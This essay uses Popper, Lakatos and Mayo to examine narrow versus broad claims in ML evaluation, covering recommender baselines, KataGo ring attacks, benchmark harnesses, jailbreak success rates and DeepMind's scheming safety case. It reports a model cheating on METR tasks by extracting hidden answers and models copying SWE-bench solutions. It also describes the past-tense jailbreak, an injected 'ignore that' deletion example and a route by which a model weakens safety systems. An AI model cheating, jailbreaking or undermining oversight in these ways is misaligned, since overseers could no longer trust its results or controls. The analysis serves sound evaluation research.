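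*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 papers from four conference series that proposed deep learning methods for recommending products or articles to users. The researchers could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared those seven methods with simple ones, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had chosen. They tried 35 settings for each simple method and used the original papers' best settings for the neural ones. Simple methods often did better than six of the seven. The stronger seventh method beat these simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

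One of the seven was Collaborative Memory Networks, or CMN. The original paper reported that CMN beat every rival on every measure on three datasets, but didn't explain how the rivals were tuned. The test hides one item that a user chose and checks whether the system ranks it in the top five. On the dataset CiteULike-a, CMN succeeded 80.7% of the time and the similar-tastes method 82.1%. On Epinions, CMN beat all the tuned methods that adapt to the user, with 42.0% against at most 38.2%. But recommending the same popular items to everyone, which the original paper hadn't tried, succeeded 54.3% of the time.

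A small budget makes these refutations more convincing, because any reasonable T would allow 35 settings. If the simple methods had lost after 35 settings, that would have been only weak evidence for the neural methods. The 11 papers that nobody could reproduce may be right or wrong.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, did a similar study of programs that solve equations related to fluid motion. They found 82 papers that compared the speed of a machine learning method with that of a standard numerical one, and 76 of these claimed a win. They considered a comparison fair only if it met two conditions:

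- The two methods are equally accurate or take equally long. A standard solver also runs faster if it uses a coarser grid, so without this condition a method could appear to be many times faster than itself.
- The standard method is an efficient one for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79%, failed at least one condition. Their evidence is therefore poor, but their claims could still be true, so McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparison for ten papers with a stronger standard method. It beat the machine learning method in seven of them. Kochkov and colleagues had reported a speedup of up to 80 times, but their solver turned out slightly slower than the stronger method. Li and colleagues had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, and their solver was still faster, but only by about 7 times.

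The seven-in-ten figure can't be applied to the whole literature, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers about problems in one or two dimensions. They also found signs that authors leave out unfavourable comparisons. In a random sample of papers in the field, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results, of which 220 gave only positive results and none gave only negative ones. Someone may therefore have found a counterexample to a published claim and never reported it.

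### Superhuman Go

The claim that a program is superhuman, or better than people, may mean that the program wins most of its games against the best human players, or that no strategy a person could use will reliably beat it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that a program could be superhuman in the first sense but not the second. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary on games against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and it could win only by making legal moves. KataGo searches ahead to choose each move, and they estimated that with 4,096 search steps per move it is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million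 steps per move.

The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

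KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single ranking by strength fits all these results. They are consistent with the claim that KataGo beats top players on average, because those players weren't using the ring trick. That average depends on the opponents, however, and KataGo would win less often against people who had learned the trick. The claim that no human strategy reliably beats KataGo is false.

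Repairs to KataGo have stopped particular attacks, but later attacks have still succeeded. Wang and colleagues' earlier adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. When they gave KataGo a rule against early passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games, but a new one trained against the repaired program found the ring attack. KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training. The existing ring attack almost stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 steps per move.

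*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and a more thorough repair, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the results of newly trained attacks.

| Repaired program | New attack | Attack's win rate | KataGo's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
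| KataGo, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |

Ring attacks also beat a Go program newly trained with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The repairs did help, since attacks on the repaired programs won less often against heavy search than the original attack had against the unrepaired KataGo. But the claim "It resists the ring attack" held only for the version each program had trained against, and failed for the next one.

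Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring a program's robustness partly by the computing power needed to train an adversary that beats it. This leads to a worst-case claim with a search budget, for example that no adversary trained with at most 5% of the program's own training compute wins more than half its games at 512 steps per move. The last attack in the table refutes that claim for the program that had gone through nine rounds.

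### The same model with different scores

As with the coding agent, naming the model isn't enough. To take most tests, a language model needs a harness, a program that gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports the model's scores on the organisation's benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and 96.7% with that same harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

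TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra leads by 55 points on that harness, so the reports ranked the two models correctly but overstated the gap by putting it at 92 points. A rival that scored 80% on the standard harness would rank above or below Astra depending on which of Astra's scores people used.

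Both of Astra's scores can support a fair claim. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the other harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A developer who claims superiority has to choose one of these comparisons and give every rival the same treatment.

With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The other 4% refute the claim that Astra is more efficient on every level. The baseline was the median number of actions among the people who completed each level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public, so the result doesn't show that Astra beats the best human players.

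The scorer can change a ranking too. In June 2026, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

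| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Sol is therefore behind Mythos or far ahead of it, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable if the claim is about doing the work as instructed. But this may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Even when cheating counts as failure, the interval for Sol runs from well below 16 hours to well above it. The Decoder also reports that only five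 of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based partly on other benchmark scores, it judges that Sol is not far beyond the best existing models.

### Broken test items

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that researchers switch to another programming test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew this advice in July after an audit of the test's 731 public tasks. In each task, a model has to change a real software project, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, identified 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30%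 of the test is broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Some hidden tests reject correct programs because they require details missing from the instructions, and others accept incomplete programs. Both faults are a serious problem for the claim that A solves every item B solves. If B passes a task and A fails it, the test may have accepted B's incomplete program or rejected A's correct one, so someone has to inspect the task before treating it as a counterexample.

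Broken tasks also affect average scores. A 3-point lead on SWE-bench Pro is about 22 tasks, and about 220 tasks are broken. If the faults affect both models equally, they may only add noise to the comparison. But a model that has seen the original programmers' code can supply details missing from the instructions, which would give it an unfair advantage. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10% of the test must be broken tasks that these models pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

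### Attack success rates

Researchers often compare the safety of two language models, or the strength of two attacks, by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets a model to produce something it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the paper's finding that measurement choices, rather than attack quality, often account for the reported differences.

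Differences in the number of tries per request have made developers' own safety figures hard to compare. If an attack works 5% of the time on any single try, a team that tries it once per request reports a 5% success rate. Another team using the same attack on the same model, but trying it ten times per request and counting any success, reports about 40% if the tries are independent.

Giving both teams the same requests, number of tries and scorer removes this problem, but the comparison can still be unfair if researchers develop their attacks on model B and then run them unchanged on model A. A may then look safer only because nobody has adapted an attack to it. The untuned LSTM had the opposite problem, since it looked worse than it was because nobody had worked on it. A fairer claim would be that critics succeed less often against A when they have the same budget for adapting attacks to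 each model. Better attacks on A could then refute the claim, provided that critics get the same chance to improve their attacks on B.

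## What is lost when a claim is narrowed to make it testable

When the coding company replaced "careful with users' files" with a claim that outsiders could test, it swapped a vague word for a definite property and limited the claim to short English messages on a standard machine. Both changes made the claim easier to test, but the first committed the company to more and the second to less.

Popper judged a statement's empirical content by how much it rules out. A claim of the form "every x in D has property P" rules out any x in D that lacks P. The word "careful" ruled out nothing definite, so replacing it with "every file outside the project folder stays byte-for-byte identical" added content. Limiting the claim to English messages removed some content, because deleting one of those files after a French message no longer counts against the claim.

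In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper uses orbits to illustrate two ways of weakening a claim. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" becomes weaker if it covers only planets, or if "circles" becomes "ellipses", because every circle is an ellipse. "All planets move in ellipses" makes both changes and is the weakest version, but astronomers were right to give up the stronger ones because the planets don't move in circles. Weakening a claim becomes a problem when people go on believing the strong version after its author has defended only the weak one.

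### Narrowing a claim after a counterexample

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher influenced by Popper, studied this kind of retreat in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). The book is an imaginary classroom debate about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

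One response is to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. This saves the formula, but nobody learns anything from the counterexample, and the next counterexample will require another redefinition. A more honest response is to claim the formula only for convex solids, which have no dents or holes. But this excludes too much, since an L-shaped block isn't convex and still satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

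Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, as if the solid were a rubber skin. That is impossible for the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces don't touch. Limiting the formula to solids that can be stretched flat in this way still covers the L-shaped block and explains why the formula fails for the hollow cube.

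The coding company has similar options if an agent empties the backup folder after a tester writes "Ignore that and free up disk space wherever you can." It could insist that a message that contradicts itself isn't really an instruction, which would be monster-barring. It could exclude every message that mentions disk space, which would also exclude many harmless requests. Or it could look for the cause. Suppose the lock on the backup folder stops the agent but not the operating system's clean-up tool, which the agent can start. The company could then limit its claim to machines without that tool. It would also be making two predictions that could fail. The first is that the tester's message is harmless on those machines, and the second is that other messages that start the tool will delete backups on the rest.

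Popper accepted a change to a theory after a failed prediction only if the theory remained at least as falsifiable. The proposal that Neptune existed met this condition because astronomers could look for the planet. Even the company's best response loses some content, because its claim no longer covers machines with the tool. The response is still honest if the company admits that the old claim was false and tests the new one on fresh messages.

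Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn the complaint about ad hoc changes into a formula. Drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, they call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. Suppose both terms are in bits. An exception that takes 40 bits to write down, and makes certain one result that previously had a probability of 1 in 1,024, gains 10 bits and costs 40. A correction of the same length that does this for 20 such results gains 200. The formula is hard to apply to explanations in plain English, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that interpretability researchers have yet to settle how to measure simplicity.

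### Robustness claims and real attackers

A claim can also be too narrow from the start. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this complaint about robustness claims in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Well over fifty papers on defenses used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable.

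Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. An attacker may not need to change anything. If a classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary images, the attacker can keep submitting them until one is misclassified. Many defenses made this easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images.

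Gilmer and colleagues also tested Madry and colleagues' defense for handwritten digits, which nobody had then broken within its stated limit of 0.3. They changed the background freely but left each digit and the pixels around it alone. Accuracy fell to zero, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries. These attacks don't refute the robustness claim, because the changes are larger than 0.3. The defenders couldn't raise the limit to cover them, since a limit that large would let an attacker turn one digit into another.

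Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with parts of it. He thought that research on small changes could be useful basic science, and that developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often they expect one. In an example from his earlier work, a defense called ALP was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers who followed the small-change rules. This means the defense gains about 13 times as much on each attacked image as it loses on each ordinary one (0.929/0.071). The 7.1% threshold comes from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack could raise it. Unlike an accuracy figure under attack, the threshold can be compared with how often a developer expects such attacks in the real world.

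Later writers have defended work on the small-change problem by arguing that solving it is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues made this argument, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make it again in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. It is correct for a system that has to resist every attack, since small changes are among the attacks. But a system can be useful without meeting that standard. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to catch the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time, even though it would have failed against a cleverer attacker.

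With the move to language models, most researchers have chosen relevance over narrow, testable claims. They study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful output, and they allow the attacker to write anything. Rando and colleagues argue that this has made progress harder to measure, because "harmful" has no formal definition and nobody can list the allowed attacks. They want each paper to state whether it is about real-world security or scientific understanding. They still want researchers to report real vulnerabilities, but they recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific work. They argue that if researchers can't solve those, there is little hope of solving the broader ones.

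### When researchers optimize the test

Goodfellow and colleagues originally proposed the small-change problem as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would also work elsewhere. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defenses were optimized for the measure itself, and their robustness didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. This is especially likely to happen when a whole field competes on a narrow claim, because the defenses that fit the test best win.

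Tests of language models have the same weakness. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense whose output filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score, since it blocks the outputs the judge would have counted as harmful. Harmful outputs that the judge misses will also get past the filter, and the score won't reflect them.

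Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, nevertheless want narrower tests. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. They also suggest measuring how much an attack raises the probability that the model starts with an agreeable phrase. This is easy to measure, but an attack can score well even if the model begins with "Sure" and then writes something harmless.

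The researchers' best suggestion is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. They then know that a successful attack exists, so if an attack method fails to find one, the method is at fault. On an ordinary model, a failed attack might also mean that the model is robust.

Schwinn and colleagues also give the case against their own proposal. Image classifiers that resisted small changes to an image sometimes failed when the colours or the weather changed. When they wrote, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading language models. People had found this weakness by experimenting with real models, and automatic attacks had missed it. Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose work on narrow problems in addition to research on real attacks. This is sensible, but a field that rewards progress on leaderboards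 will also need to reward people who find attacks that no leaderboard covers.

### Exploration

People who find new attacks often start without a precise claim, and so do many interpretability researchers. Leavitt and Morcos want hypotheses to be falsifiable, but they also defend intuition as the source of them. They accept a picture of what a neuron responds to as a source of ideas, as long as someone then tests those ideas by other means.

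Their example of a misleading intuition is the bell curve. In one dimension, most points from a normal distribution lie near the centre. With 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2's activations, and a standard deviation of 1 in each, about 95% of the points lie between 26.3 and 29.1 units from the centre. The natural intuition that most points would still lie near the centre is wrong, but it led to a definite guess that a short calculation could refute.

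A rule that every paper must test a general claim would discourage exploratory work. The discovery that tiny changes fool image classifiers began as a surprising observation, without a security claim. Researchers can often state exploratory results as existence claims instead, such as "here is a prompt that gets past this model's safeguards". One case proves such a claim, so the researcher loses nothing by being precise. Researchers could demonstrate the past-tense attack with a request that anyone could try, without a theory of why it worked.

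### What a refuted "never" leaves out

The claim that a coding agent never changes a file outside the project folder leaves out how often the agent fails and how much damage it does. The claim is false for an agent that changes a temporary file outside the folder once in a million runs, and also for one that empties the backup folder once in fifty. A customer choosing between the two needs to know how their failures differ. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, so critics also have less reason to look for further failures.

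A claim that a language model never produces harmful text can be proved false by an output that gives an attacker nothing new. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker can ask the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker already has. They also accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, although most can still produce harmful output under attack. The claim is false for both generations, so testing it can't show the improvement. Measuring the rate of harmful outputs can, although the average may improve while the worst cases stay just as bad.

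### How much falsifiability should count

Some researchers treat falsifiability as a requirement. Leavitt and Morcos open their paper with Popper's remark that if a statement isn't falsifiable, "it does not speak about reality". The strongest argument for this requirement is that if no result could count against a claim, favourable results can't support it either, since its author would have claimed support whatever the result. Anyone who trusted saliency maps because they looked sensible would have been just as satisfied with maps of a network with random weights.

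The requirement that claims be falsifiable fits reassurances better than warnings. The warning "This model has a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave" claims that something exists, and no feasible search could refute it. A developer would still be foolish to ignore the warning if there were some evidence for it. A developer who replies that the model has no such trigger is making a universal claim, and it is fair to ask what would refute that claim.

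Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability one of four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. But they also list it among many explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Another virtue is precision, the expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true. An explanation that leaves 1,024 outcomes equally likely has a precision of −10 bits, and one that leaves four equally likely has a precision of −2 bits. Precision is close to Popper's idea of content, but it comes in degrees.

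Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their position with the example of a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is accurate and falsifiable, since one wrong number would refute it, and it proves what the output will be. But nobody would want it as an explanation, because it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing about other inputs. They also rate all four interpretability methods they compare as falsifiable, so falsifiability can't help anyone choose between them. An explanation's simplicity, its success on new data and how hard it is to vary might help. But these virtues can conflict, and the framework has no fixed weights for them, so two researchers could apply it honestly and prefer different explanations.

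Others would judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, built to answer a stated set of questions about it. An explanation can then be good for predicting the effects of ablation but bad for finding rare failures, and researchers don't need to argue about which explanation describes the network's one true algorithm. This is also the best defense of the spam filter. Usefulness can be tested too, for example by checking whether engineers find more faults with the explanation than without it. But a false explanation can be useful, as Ptolemy's astronomy was for predicting the planets' positions. People who rely on a false explanation may not notice when they start asking questions it can't answer.

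Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed the error had the claim been false. A claim can be falsifiable and still face only weak tests. The coding agent's 2,995 clean runs were a severe test of the claim that its rate of damage is below 0.1%, because if the rate were 0.1% or more, the test would have found damage at least 95% of the time. But if the rate were 0.01%, the same test would have found no damage about 74% of the time, so the runs are weak evidence that the rate is below 0.01%, even though that claim is also falsifiable.

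Mayo's standard is the most useful of these for weighing a result because it applies to the test as well as the claim. It also shows why an explanation that can't fail its own test gains no support by passing. Its weakness is that estimating the chance of catching an error requires knowing roughly what the error would look like. Nobody can convincingly estimate that chance for a model that may hide its aims. A severe test of a narrow claim may also be a very weak test of the broad claim people care about.

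### Testing the bridge assumption

Inferring the broad claim from the narrow one requires a bridge assumption that if the narrow claim is true, the broad claim is true. A reasonable working rule is to publish both claims side by side, write down the bridge assumption, and look for cases in which the narrow claim is true and the broad one is false. In the experiment on handwritten digits, for example, the classifier still resisted changes of up to 0.3, but an attacker could easily fool it without making the digit unreadable.

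A short calculation shows when to stop testing N and start testing A. If N and A are both true, B must be true, so

P(B is false) ≤ P(N is false) + P(A is false)

Suppose a developer puts the chance that N is false at 1% and the chance that A is false at 20%. The chance that B is false is then at most 21%. Reducing the chance that N is false to 0.01% would lower this limit only to 20.01%, so the developer would do better to reduce the doubt about A.

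The rule works only if B is clear enough for people to recognize when it is false. If B is only "the model is aligned", its author can dispute every supposed counterexample to the bridge. Testing a bridge on the system in question can also be hard, since it requires finding out whether B is true, so critics often have to use a different system. The author may then reply that the two systems aren't comparable, which is fair if the author can name the difference and test whether it matters.

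#### A probe that reads sentiment

Suppose a shop uses BERT to process customer reviews. An engineer trains a probe on one layer's activations, and the probe tells positive reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. From this result, N, the engineer concludes B, that BERT computes each review's sentiment and uses it to produce its output. The bridge assumption is that a network computes and uses whatever a probe can read from its activations.

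*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists inferring a broad claim from a narrow one as a common mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. It also contains a counterexample, in which a probe on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The narrow claim that sentiment could be decoded from the network was true, but the broad claim that the network had learned sentiment was false, since it had never been trained.

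The engineer could strengthen N by requiring the probe to do better on the trained network than on randomized copies. But to show that BERT uses the information, the engineer would still have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

Whether this matters depends on what the shop wants to do. If it wants to sort reviews into positive and negative, it can use the probe directly and only has to assume that future reviews will resemble the ones in the test. But if the shop uses BERT to rank reviews by helpfulness and worries that it marks down the negative ones, the probe's accuracy gives the shop no reason to believe that BERT does this, or to remove the sentiment information from the network.

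#### The Gemini safety case

DeepMind's narrow claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro is that the model failed certain tests of stealth and situational awareness. Concluding from this that the model can't cause severe harm inside the company requires at least two assumptions: that a model that fails these tests also lacks the abilities in real use, and that severe harm requires both abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues judged the stealth tests, like the awareness tests, to be only weak evidence that Gemini lacks the ability in deployment. The evidence was thinner for the premise that supervised humans can't cause severe harm. DeepMind described this evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples, only a short appeal to how well oversight of human employees had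 worked in the past.

The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to this premise as worded, though narrowing the top claim to covert scheming would exclude it. The reviewers also describe a route to harm that is harder to exclude. A model could weaken the company's safety systems, deliberately or because employees rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. The first model might never cause severe harm itself, and a test of its abilities wouldn't reveal the danger. This hypothetical scenario doesn't refute the premise as a real case would, but DeepMind would need a reason to rule it out.

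A narrowed claim also leaves a gap between rounds of testing. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google's model card relies on the assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round won't reach the dangerous level either. Google can test this assumption by running the evaluations on a model developed between rounds, and a single model that had reached the dangerous level would refute it.

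The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. The test results alone were useful for deciding which evaluations DeepMind should build next, but they are much weaker grounds for letting the model change live services. That decision also depends on the risk of accidents, the tools and long-term memory the model will have, and who will use it. "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. If Google gives the model new tools or extends it to services such as Search and Android, the old test results will still be true but will no longer be sufficient reason to deploy it.
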